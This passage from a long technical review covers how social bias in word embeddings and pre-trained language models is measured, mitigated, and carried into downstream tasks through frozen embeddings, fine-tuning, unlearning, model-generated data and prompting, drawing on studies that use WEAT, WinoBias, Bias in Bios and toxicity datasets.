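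To cover a wide range of bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made some word vectors less biased and others more biased. One method changed the text used to train the vectors. Dropping sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduced bias, and dropping sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" increased it. The other method, Attract-Repel, changed vectors that were already trained by pulling some pairs of words together and pushing others apart. The researchers avoided Hard Debias, which leaves clusters of neighbouring words intact, because they expected it to change WEAT scores but not the task results.

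They compared word2vec's skip-gram vectors with fastText vectors, which also use vectors for the sequences of letters within a word. The tasks were coreference resolution in English, tested on WinoBias, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. For each task they measured gaps in precision and in recall (another name for the TPR).

Spanish required new word lists. In the existing translation of WEAT, the words for both science and art were nearly all grammatically feminine, as in "ciencia" and "escultura", and words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of these words with pairs such as "científico" and "científica". They also wrote a new name-based test for bias against migrants.

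Only word2vec on the coreference task produced a clear positive correlation:

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall when the text was altered |

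The overall result for English hate speech combines two opposite trends. The correlation with the recall gap was moderately positive for vectors altered by Attract-Repel and moderately negative for vectors trained on altered text. The Spanish experiments had fewer data points, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think the positive result for migrants is probably noise.

They had expected coreference to show the clearest relationship, because WinoBias and WEAT both use words about careers. They attribute fastText's weaker results to the parts its words share. The vector for "childish" includes vectors for "child" and "ish", so it is harder to change one word's associations without affecting other words.

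The two types of vectors also produced opposite precision gaps in English hate speech detection before any alteration. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. Recall was 6 points lower for hate speech against men with both types.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing and should test applications directly. They examined only one intrinsic measure and did not test text generation.

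### Word lists from the test set

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the intrinsic and extrinsic measures had usually tested different biases. A WEAT test on mathematics and the arts, for example, has little to do with whether a system links "she" to "secretary".

They therefore took their WEAT word lists from each task's test set. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For English hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful and harmless tweets, and of tweets about men and about women. They also compared tweets in white-sounding and African American-sounding English. They produced 45 versions of each embedding: the original, 20 trained on altered text and 24 altered by Attract-Repel.

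The table shows the range of Spearman correlations (which compare rank orders) between WEAT and gaps in precision, recall and F1:

| Task | Lists from the test set | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, dialect | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

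For coreference, the correlations were near zero with the standard lists and high with the matched lists. But Katô and Miyao also used each set of lists to decide how to alter the vectors, so the comparison changed two things at once. With the standard lists, they altered words about careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts, which may have had little effect on the occupations in WinoBias. The near-zero correlations may therefore partly reflect a lack of relevant variation in the vectors. The high correlations also come from embeddings that they had deliberately made more or less biased, so WEAT might be less reliable for choosing between unaltered embeddings.

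For hate speech, the correlations were weak but not entirely random. If vectors associate African American English with hateful words, a detector should flag more harmless tweets in that dialect, which lowers precision, and catch more hateful ones, which raises recall. Katô and Miyao used this reasoning to predict the direction of each gap. With lists from the test set, all eight correlations with precision and recall had the expected sign, though only one (0.33) was statistically significant.

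They suggest that WEAT fits WinoBias better than hate speech detection because a coreference system has to link a pronoun to one of two occupations, which resembles what WEAT measures. A tweet containing a hateful word, by contrast, is not always hateful. Their word lists may also partly explain the weaker fit, since the harmless words in the gender test included "long", "star" and a dash.

Katô and Miyao advise against replacing WinoBias with WEAT, because an F1 gap of about 0.1 remained even when the WEAT score was zero. Their method also requires the task's test set, which a developer can use to measure the task's bias directly.

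### Swapping the vectors

A more direct way to test whether vectors affect a task is to replace them and retrain, keeping the task data and type of model the same. Zhao and colleagues did this with a neural coreference system when they introduced WinoBias. After replacing names in the training data with neutral codes, they swapped the system's GloVe vectors for debiased ones. The F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 21.3 to 7.9 points where the answer required knowledge of the world, and from 16.1 to 0.9 where grammar determined the answer. Performance on ordinary text stayed about the same.

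The task data was another source of bias. Over 80 per cent of the entities that the training corpus referred to with gendered pronouns were male. When Zhao and colleagues kept GloVe but added a gender-swapped copy of the corpus, the gaps fell to 5.9 and 2.8 points. With both changes, the gaps were 1.1 and 2.1 points.

Debiased vectors can also make a task model more biased. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained neural networks on Bias in Bios, the collection of biographies labelled by occupation, with different frozen GloVe vectors. They also tested how well a second classifier could predict a person's gender from each network's internal representation:

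| Input | Accuracy on occupations | Average TPR gap | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, gender words removed from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard Debias | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Hard Debias applied to all words | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Standard Hard Debias increased the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues explain that about 95 per cent of the words in a biography are neutral, and that their small, varied gender associations partly mask the signal from gendered words such as "she" and "Mr". Hard Debias removes the associations of neutral words but keeps those of gendered words, so the signal becomes clearer. Applying it to every word removes the gender associations of both neutral and gendered words.

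The second step of Hard Debias, which equalises pairs such as "he" and "she", produced most of the improvement in the all-words version. On its own it reduced the gap to 0.080, whereas removing the gender direction without equalising pairs increased it to 0.103. Prost and colleagues don't report variation between training runs, so small differences, such as 0.069 versus 0.070, mean little.

*Null It Out* reports a more thorough method on the same biographies, using fastText vectors and a logistic classifier. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats this many times. It cut the root-mean-square TPR gap across occupations from 0.184 to 0.089, but accuracy fell from 78.1 to 73.0 per cent.

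A classifier that used only word counts had a gap of 0.203, so the gap with fastText need not come from stereotypes in the embedding. The fastText classifier could have learned the link between gender and occupation from the biographies and used the vectors only to distinguish men from women. Removing gender information from the vectors reduces the gap whether the link came from the embedding or the biographies.

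### Poor prediction and absent effects

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues showed that WEAT often fails to predict bias in a task, but bias in the vectors may still affect the task. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), which extends the question to transformers, calls an intrinsic bias "only theoretically harmful" without evidence from a concrete task. That is a fair warning about intrinsic scores, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' results include evidence of an effect. Switching from fastText to word2vec changed the precision gap by 14 points with the same task and training data.

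Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, provide a clearer example, because they measured both WEAT and WinoBias on the same sets of vectors. Their own method removes a direction related to word frequency before applying Hard Debias. The WinoBias gaps below are for sentences that require knowledge of the world:

| Vectors | WEAT, career and family | WEAT, maths and arts | WEAT, science and arts | WinoBias gap (F1 points) |
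|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 29.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 1.82 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 12.0 |
| Hard Debias | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 19.7 |
| Hard Debias on all words | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 10.4 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 1.53 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 7.7 |

GN-GloVe scored worse than GloVe on all three WEAT tests but reduced the WinoBias gap by more than half. The two versions of Hard Debias had identical WEAT scores, but one had nearly twice the WinoBias gap of the other. Anyone who looked only at WEAT would have missed these effects. This is probably because these WEAT tests used names, whereas WinoBias depends on pronouns, which only the all-words version of Hard Debias neutralises.

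Matching the word lists does not always solve the problem. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) tests sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". A biased system is more accurate when "they" refers to the nurse than when it refers to the doctor. Dawkins replaced only the static vectors in a system that also used contextual ones. Hard Debias cut the gap on the original WinoBias from 29.0 to 7.4 points, but on the new sentences only from 17.4 to 14.3. This fits Gonen and Goldberg's finding that words with similar gender associations stay close together after debiasing.

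Dawkins also measured how strongly the test's adjectives were associated with its female occupations rather than its male ones. Among four of the five sets of vectors, those with a stronger association had a larger gap on the new sentences. The exception was the repeated-removal method from *Null It Out*, which produced the weakest association (0.017, compared with 0.064 for GloVe) and the largest gap (22.4 points).

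Similar results from different embeddings do not prove that the embedding step is harmless either. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared nine frozen embeddings, from GloVe and fastText to two recent OpenAI models, on 24,000 synthetic CVs. They trained scoring models on scores deliberately biased by gender, then checked how many of the 100 best candidates by unbiased score appeared in each model's top 100. With GloVe, the model's top 100 included 98 per cent of the men from the unbiased top 100 and 35 per cent of the women. Across the nine embeddings, the gap between men and women ranged from 49 to 63 percentage points.

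With all nine, classifiers also predicted gender correctly for at least 96.9 per cent of applicants. Using this information helped every model predict the biased scores. When Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used biographies without names, pronouns or titles, the gaps fell to between 9 and 21 points, even though classifiers could still predict gender with 75 to 80 per cent accuracy.

Isley and colleagues went further by replacing the embedding with a language model's ratings of each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered important. They trained on the same biased scores as before. Gender was much harder to predict from these ratings, and changing the gender presented in an application had almost no effect on its predicted score, even at the highest level of bias against women.

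## From a pre-trained model through fine-tuning

When developers freeze an embedding, its associations stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the pre-trained model itself, which may weaken an association, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Studies disagree about how much of the original bias remains in the finished system.

### What fine-tuning changes

To turn a model such as BERT into a classifier, a developer replaces the output layer that predicts words with a new one that gives each label a score. The new layer starts with random weights. The training program then runs labelled examples through the whole network and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The other weights start from their pre-trained values, so what the model learned in pre-training tends to remain unless changing it reduces the error on the task data. LoRA, a variant that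 uses fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small extra matrices that adjust their output.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why a bias can survive this process. If w holds the weights, x the input and y the correct label (0 or 1), each training example moves w by a small multiple of

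(y − σ(w · x)) x

Suppose a pre-trained model has a weight of 0.5 for relevant experience and 1 for signs that an applicant is male. A company fine-tunes it on applications with all signs of gender removed, so the gender entry of the input x is always 0. Each update to the gender weight multiplies the error by this 0, so the weight stays at 1 however long training lasts. If a later application shows that the applicant is male, the model's score rises by 1, which multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.7.

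If the task data do contain signs of gender, training can adjust the weight to fit the labels, as in the earlier example of recruiters' scores. With enough data and training, the weight's starting value no longer matters. In general, fine-tuning a linear model leaves it unchanged in every direction that the task examples do not cover. Large networks are not linear, so this rule is only a guide for them.

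### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pre-trained model carry over to the fine-tuned system, where they can cause further harm. In a version they call weaker, the pre-trained model at least mostly determines the harm. In their statistical tests, the strong form predicts that upstream bias has a significant effect on downstream bias, and a larger one than bias in the task data does. Some bias could therefore carry over even if the strong form is false.

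How much the pre-trained model determines bias in downstream decisions affects who should deal with that bias. If the pre-trained model largely determined the outcome, its publisher could correct the bias once and protect everyone who builds on the model.

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight model similar to BERT, on two tasks. The first was to predict people's occupations from their biographies in the Bias in Bios collection, with pronouns removed. For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate (TPR) for women's biographies by the TPR for men's, so a ratio below 1 means the classifier misses women in that occupation more often than men. They measured upstream bias with Kurita and colleagues' log-probability test for "she" and "he".

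The second task was to identify toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags as toxic. For each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", downstream bias is the FPR for comments that mention the term divided by the overall FPR:

P(T̂ = 1 | I = i, T = 0) / P(T̂ = 1 | T = 0)

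T is 1 if a comment is actually toxic, T̂ is the classifier's label and I is the identity term. The paper's printed formula swaps the zeros and ones, which would measure missed toxic comments, but its prose describes the standard false positive rate. To measure upstream bias, the researchers had RoBERTa complete sentences about people from each group and scored how negative the 20 most likely completions were.

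Before any intervention, upstream and downstream bias had a correlation of 0.43 across the 28 occupations and 0.59 across the identity terms. This is what bias transfer would produce, but so would stereotypes that appear in both the pre-training text and the task data. Steed and colleagues therefore changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones, added noise to the embedding layer, or applied SentDebias, a method similar to Hard Debias. They also altered the task data. The table shows how closely the pattern of downstream bias after each change correlated with the original pattern:

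| Change | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias at 50 times normal strength | 0.96 | – |
| Equal numbers of women and men in each occupation | 0.94 | – |
| Toxic comments with identity terms removed | – | 0.99 |
| All comments with identity terms removed | – | 0.93 |
| All comments with identity terms removed, no pre-training | – | 0.09 |

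For biographies, removing pre-training destroyed the original pattern of upstream bias (the correlation was −0.08) but barely changed the pattern downstream. The classifier learned nearly the same disparities from the task data alone. The result for comments is harder to interpret, because removing pre-training cut accuracy from 94.3 to 67.4 per cent. The typical bias also shrank slightly in that test, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not.

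A correlation shows whether the pattern of gaps stays the same, but not whether the gaps shrink. If a treatment halved the logarithm of every TPR ratio, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation of 0.96 for SentDebias therefore cannot by itself show that debiasing failed. Steed and colleagues' plots are better evidence of failure, because the ratios stayed mostly constant at every strength of debiasing. Male surgeons remained 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to have their occupation recognised.

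### The regression

Steed and colleagues then used a regression to separate upstream bias from bias in the task data. For biographies, the equation was

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of women + controls

where the share of women is their proportion among the biographies for that occupation. In the unaltered model, upstream bias accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation on its own. Adding the share of women raised this to 50 per cent and changed β₁ from 0.043 to −0.068. Among occupations with the same share of women, those that RoBERTa associated more strongly with women therefore had slightly lower TPR ratios.

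Across all the pre-trained versions, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of women corresponded to a 6.5 per cent higher TPR ratio. Reducing upstream bias by 0.3, about as much as debiasing achieved for nurses, corresponded to a change of only 0.5 per cent in the ratio. These results contradict the strong form of the hypothesis for this task.

For comments, FPR was 6.3 per cent higher when the toxic share of an identity term's mentions was ten percentage points higher, and 3.7 per cent higher when upstream negative sentiment was one standard deviation higher. Steed and colleagues conclude that the task data explain most of the correlation between upstream and downstream bias in both tasks, but their full results support this less well for comments. If the task data explained the correlation, the coefficient on upstream bias should have fallen when they controlled for toxic mentions,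 but in the unaltered model it only went from 0.569 to 0.568.

The result also depends on the upstream measure. Replacing sentiment with the probability of each identity term in toxic and harmless sentences reduced the coefficient from 0.40 to 0.29, which was no longer statistically significant. That analysis had only 50 observations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Changing the task data

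The share of women in the data is closely related to the TPR ratio, but the disparities remained when Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. Balancing the numbers doesn't change what the biographies contain, so a classifier can still learn to recognise surgeons by words that are more common in the biographies of male surgeons.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT. Rebalancing failed again, so they tried removing words that reveal gender indirectly. They searched BERT's vectors for common words close to "he" or "she", checked the results by hand and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the disparity in every occupation for the pre-trained model. Changing the task data can therefore reduce disparity even after pre-training, if it removes the clues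 the classifier relies on.

Removing identity terms from the toxicity data did not have the same benefit. Even after Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned the terms, the pre-trained model's pattern of bias had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. For a model without pre-training, the correlation was 0.09. The pre-trained classifier labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult, and that fine-tuning then connected such words with toxicity.

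This is strong evidence that a bias can carry over, and it comes from the same experiments that found little effect from upstream debiasing. It also fits the linear example, in which removing gender from the task data preserved the old gender weight. Deleting every mention of a group also deletes the harmless examples that could have corrected the model.

### Mitigation before fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that some upstream corrections last through later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing bias, discarded the output layer, and fine-tuned the model again on a second dataset without further mitigation.

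For hate speech, they reduced bias by penalising the classifier for relying on group terms such as "Muslim". The training objective was

classification error + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction when the program removes the term w from the text x, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They used comments from Gab, a social network, and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They then tested the models on 77,000 template sentences, adding up the differences between the FPR for each group term and the overall FPR. Lower scores are better:

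| Training | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only, no mitigation | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other dataset first, no mitigation | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other dataset first, with mitigation | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with mitigation | 4.2 | 3.8 |

A first round of training with mitigation reduced bias in both cases, but a first round without it produced at least two thirds of the improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on more hate speech data. The remaining difference for Gab (14.0 versus 12.2) is small compared with the variation between runs. Mitigation had a clearer effect when the two rounds used different halves of the Gab data. The score was then 21.5 with no first round, 17.7 after a first round without mitigation and 10.0 after one with it.

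In another test, Jin and colleagues used adversarial training in the first round to keep the classifier from detecting African American English. After fine-tuning on a new dataset, the classifier labelled 81.2 per cent of tweets in that dialect as harmless, compared with 79.0 per cent after an ordinary first round and 78.8 per cent with no first round. They assumed that all these tweets were harmless, which is only approximately true.

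Coreference was an exception. The gap on WinoBias was 8.0 F1 points after direct fine-tuning. It rose to 10.5 when the model first learned to classify biographies, and to 9.3 when that stage included bias mitigation. Mitigation offset part of the increase, but the gap was smallest without the extra stage.

Jin and colleagues explain the lasting effects by how the network changes during training. Their penalty reduced both the importance of group terms and the gradient of that importance, which is its sensitivity to small changes in the weights. The next round of fine-tuning was therefore less likely to make the terms important again.

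### Unlearning stereotypes before decisions about people

More recent work applies a similar idea to larger models. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) changed the associations of Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), then used these models to make predictions from tables of personal data.

The first stage used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training objective had four parts. The first part lowered the probability of the stereotypical answer, and the second raised the probability of the anti-stereotypical one. The third penalised the squared difference between the two probabilities, and the fourth kept the model's predictions on neutral text close to the original ones. The third part was essential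 for two of the models, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Without it, they gave the anti-stereotypical answer probabilities of 1.000 and 0.992, which replaced one bias with its opposite.

In the second stage, Arzaghi and colleagues turned each row of a table into text and fine-tuned the models with LoRA. The tasks were to predict employment, whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, and credit risk. The next table shows the gap between the probabilities of the two answers in the first stage, followed by the equalized odds gap in each task. The latter is the TPR gap between men and women plus the FPR gap. Each cell gives the figures without and with unlearning:

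| Model | Gap between answers | Employment | Income | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Unlearning cut the gap between answers by 85 to 93 per cent, but it cut the equalized odds gap for employment and income by only 4 to 11 per cent. Some bias evidently carried over from the pre-trained models, but most of the disparity must have had other sources. The task data are an obvious candidate. In the employment data, 51 per cent of the men and 41 per cent of the women had jobs, and the income texts stated each person's sex.

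The credit results are much less reliable. The dataset covers only 1,000 people, and the fine-tuned models were right 64 to 68 per cent of the time, while a simple logistic regression on the original table reached 73.8 per cent. The gap nearly doubled for Llama-3.1 and halved for Phi-3, though both changes could be largely chance.

Equalized odds and demographic parity each improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and task (p = 0.019 for each). The difference in accuracy between men and women shrank in seven of the nine, which was not significant (p = 0.089). These p-values come from a sign test, which counts improvements regardless of size and assumes the nine results are independent, although they come from three models and three datasets.

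The models had not lost their gender associations in general. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers a wider range of stereotypes, the gap fell by 31 per cent for Llama-3.1, 25 per cent for Gemma-2 and 5 per cent for Phi-3. Yet equalized odds improved more for Phi-3 than for Llama-3.1 in every task, so a developer could not have used the CrowS-Pairs results to predict which model would benefit most.

### Biases that survive in images and summaries

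Salman and colleagues tested their account of bias transfer by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and training an image classifier on the collection. They then adapted the model to other tasks whose training pictures contained no such squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused mistakes when they retrained only the output layer and, to a lesser extent, when they fine-tuned every layer. The amount of transfer did not depend on how many of the original pictures had a square.

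They next tried to correct the bias by adding squares at random across all the classes in the task data, so that a square no longer indicated any class. This worked when they fine-tuned the whole network but not when they retrained only the output layer. A balanced dataset may therefore be enough to correct bias with one method of adaptation but not with another.

Yellow squares are artificial, so Salman and colleagues also used pictures of celebrities. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on data in which the old people were mostly men and the young people mostly women. They then adapted it using only women, half old and half young. The model still tended to classify men as old, even after full fine-tuning. When they froze the earlier layers, the bias also remained after training on equal numbers of old and young men and women.

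The researchers also tested a bias they had not created. Models trained on ImageNet associate yellow circles with tennis balls. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with no tennis balls, these models still changed their predictions when a yellow circle appeared in a picture, but models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

In text summarisation, a pre-trained association can appear as a false statement. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied associations between names and nationalities in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* For example, a summariser might use a person's name to assign them a nationality that the article never mentions. Ladhak and colleagues report that changing the fine-tuning data or the adaptation method could reduce the number of such fabrications but did not change the types of bias that appeared. A summariser can add almost any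 detail, so its training examples can hardly correct every association.

Feng et al. (2023) traced political bias from opinions in the pre-training data to language models, and then to biased predictions in hate speech and misinformation detection.

### Groups described and groups served

Some disparities probably have little to do with a model's associations. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) distinguish how a model represents words about a group from how well it works for members of that group. Correcting the representations will make the model work better for members only if they use those words more often than other people do, or use them differently.

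One illustration uses an imaginary population from the north, south, east and west. Each region uses the name of one other region as a negative word, and southerners use "northern". A sentiment classifier trained on their writing learns that "northern" is negative. If a developer removes this association, the classifier becomes worse at recognising southerners' complaints and no better for northerners, who never use the word.

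Real examples are similar but less extreme. Cabello and colleagues cite research that found the names of male pop stars were among the best indicators that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. Correcting the vectors for those names would mainly affect the fans' posts. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, since members of the targeted group use them differently from other people.

Cabello and colleagues also compared association scores with performance for men and women in 13 pre-trained models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The performance test measured how often a model's guess for a missing word matched the one people had chosen. They found no consistent relationship. They report only the direction of each correlation, but their published scores imply a correlation of about −0.04 between the size of the pronoun bias and that of the gap in precision between men and women.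 With 13 models, this rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

They did not fine-tune the models, so their results do not directly test bias transfer. Their argument is most relevant to dialect and other differences in how people write. It applies less to Bias in Bios, where the classifier might disadvantage the people the biographies describe, or to comments that the classifier flags because they mention a group.

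### Fine-tuning data written by a model

All these studies treat the pre-trained model and the task data as separate sources of bias. The two are no longer separate when developers use a language model to write some of the task data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the spread and amplification of bias through such data "bias inheritance" in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*.

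If D₀ is the original dataset and Dₐ the generated one, their bias ratio is

γ = |Dₐ| / |D₀ ∪ Dₐ|

Li and colleagues varied the share of model-written examples in the training set from 0 to 50 per cent. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote these examples and was then trained on them. For gender, the training set had 3,600 biographies from six professions, so at 20 per cent the model had written 720 of them. The researchers prompted the model to produce six kinds of biased text, with stereotypes that were either explicit or implied, for example by a name.

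The fine-tuned model became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's, for every kind of bias and at every ratio. The training set stayed the same size, so adding generated biographies meant using fewer real ones, but that alone would not explain why accuracy rose for men. When the researchers asked the model to recommend salaries, the amounts increased for both sexes but generally more for men.

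Because of these prompts, the experiment tests what biased data can do but doesn't estimate the bias in ordinary generated data. However, Li and colleagues also used neutral prompts that neither indicated gender nor balanced it, and these produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations. Leaving gender out of the prompt is therefore not a reliable safeguard, because the model may still add gender assumptions of its own.

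The bias in hiring recommendations grew over several rounds of generation and fine-tuning, and performance eventually declined for the majority group as well.

In experiments on Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures, adding generated data at ratios of 10 and 20 per cent generally improved performance on tasks such as hate speech detection. Performance fell on tasks more directly concerned with prejudice against particular groups, such as detecting misogyny. A developer who checked only general accuracy could therefore conclude that the generated data had helped.

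Li and colleagues tried three remedies: adding a warning that the text may be biased, masking words related to the groups, and training the model to keep generated text close to real text. None worked best for every task and type of bias. They mostly left data generated by a different model for future research. Such data might introduce new associations, whereas a model trained on its own examples can only repeat or amplify what it has already learned.

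### Why the results differ

Whether the task data contain the feature in question explains much of the conflict. Biographies in the task data contain many clues to gender and come with the correct occupations, so fine-tuning can teach the classifier the same disparities whatever it learned in pre-training. The task data contained no comments with the word "gay" in Steed and colleagues' deletion test, and no yellow circles marking tennis balls in Salman and colleagues' experiment. In both cases the classifier relied on what it had learned in pre-training.

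The upstream treatments also differ. SentDebias subtracts a few directions from the vectors, and Gonen and Goldberg showed that such a step can leave much of the bias information in static embeddings. Jin et al. and Arzaghi et al. instead trained the network to make different predictions. Steed et al. see no contradiction between their results and those of Jin et al., whose mitigation was itself a round of fine-tuning and so could overwrite earlier biases.

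Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure success. In the larger datasets that Arzaghi and colleagues tested, unlearning reduced equalized odds gaps by about a tenth at most. If a treatment shrank every disparity measured by Steed and colleagues by a tenth, the correlation between the disparities before and after treatment would still be 1, and the treatment would appear to have had no effect. A sign test has the opposite weakness, since it counts eight tiny improvements as much as eight large ones.

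Freezing the model after a successful correction does not necessarily make the correction last. Jin and colleagues found that it increased bias in two of three cases. For tweets in African American English, the share that the classifier correctly passed fell from 81.2 to 64.8 per cent. Accuracy on the task also fell, from 91.2 to 83.3 per cent. They suggest that a frozen network has less capacity to learn the new task, so the classifier relies more on simple but misleading clues.

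These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in several ways. RoBERTa is much smaller than Llama-3.1, and full fine-tuning on 400,000 biographies can change a model far more than LoRA training on 1,000 credit records. To separate the causes, researchers would need to apply one upstream treatment to one model and vary only the amount and content of the task data.

In a presentation of their work, Steed and colleagues recommend choosing data carefully for both pre-training and fine-tuning. Arzaghi and colleagues found some evidence that corrections at two stages can reinforce each other. For the employment task, they froze Llama-3.1 and trained a logistic regression on its vectors. The demographic parity gap was 0.084 originally, 0.071 after unlearning, and 0.080 when they instead added copies of the task data with each person's gender reversed. With both changes, it fell to 0.014.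 The other two models showed almost the same improvement on this task. Combining the two methods brought no such gain when Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the models instead of freezing them.

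## From a pre-trained model through prompting

Fine-tuning can overwrite an association because the labelled examples change the model's weights. Prompting changes only the input, so the weights from pre-training stay the same. Instructions and examples in the prompt can still alter the answer because the network processes them together with the question, but the association remains in the weights and can affect the answer to the next prompt.

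Prompting also makes it easier to compare bias before and after adaptation. Fine-tuning a classifier replaces the output layer, so Steed and colleagues had to compare word probabilities upstream with classification errors downstream. A prompted model produces text at both stages, so researchers can count the same kinds of output in each.

### Selection bias

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, used this advantage to test the bias transfer hypothesis on Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The main task was WinoBias, where a model has to link a pronoun to one of two occupations. The intrinsic measure was which occupation the model favoured when it continued a text. The extrinsic measure was its answer to a multiple-choice question with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options.

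Their metric, selection bias, is the same at both stages. For an occupation o, it is

SB(o) = P(model chooses o | male pronoun) − P(model chooses o | female pronoun)

If a model chooses "carpenter" in 80 per cent of the sentences with a male pronoun and 30 per cent of those with a female one, the selection bias is 50 points. A negative value indicates a female association. The average bias is the mean of the absolute values across 40 occupations. Sivakumar and colleagues measured transfer by calculating the Pearson correlation between the occupations' selection biases before and after prompting.

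| Model | Average bias, continuing a text | Instructions only (zero-shot) | With three examples (few-shot) | Correlation with intrinsic bias (zero-shot, few-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25.7% | 0.98, 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 27.8% | 29.2% | 0.98, 0.98 |

Every published zero-shot accuracy and bias figure for Mistral is identical to the one for Llama 3 8B, which is probably a copying error.

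Bias can shrink and still transfer, as it did in the larger Llama model. The model's average bias fell by more than half under zero-shot prompting, but it still associated most of the same occupations with men.

Much of the reduction in Llama 3 8B's bias came from better accuracy. In half of the WinoBias sentences, grammar determines the answer, and a model that always gets these right has a selection bias of zero. With a zero-shot prompt, the model's accuracy on them rose from 81 to 95 per cent, and its bias fell from 27.7 to 7.3 per cent. In the other sentences, where grammar allows either occupation, its bias rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7 per cent. The 70B model's bias fell even in these sentences, from 38.4 to 17.1 per cent. That drop may partly reflect the "Unknown" option, because a model that chooses it for both pronouns shows no selection bias, even if it associates the occupations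 with a gender.

### What the correlation shows

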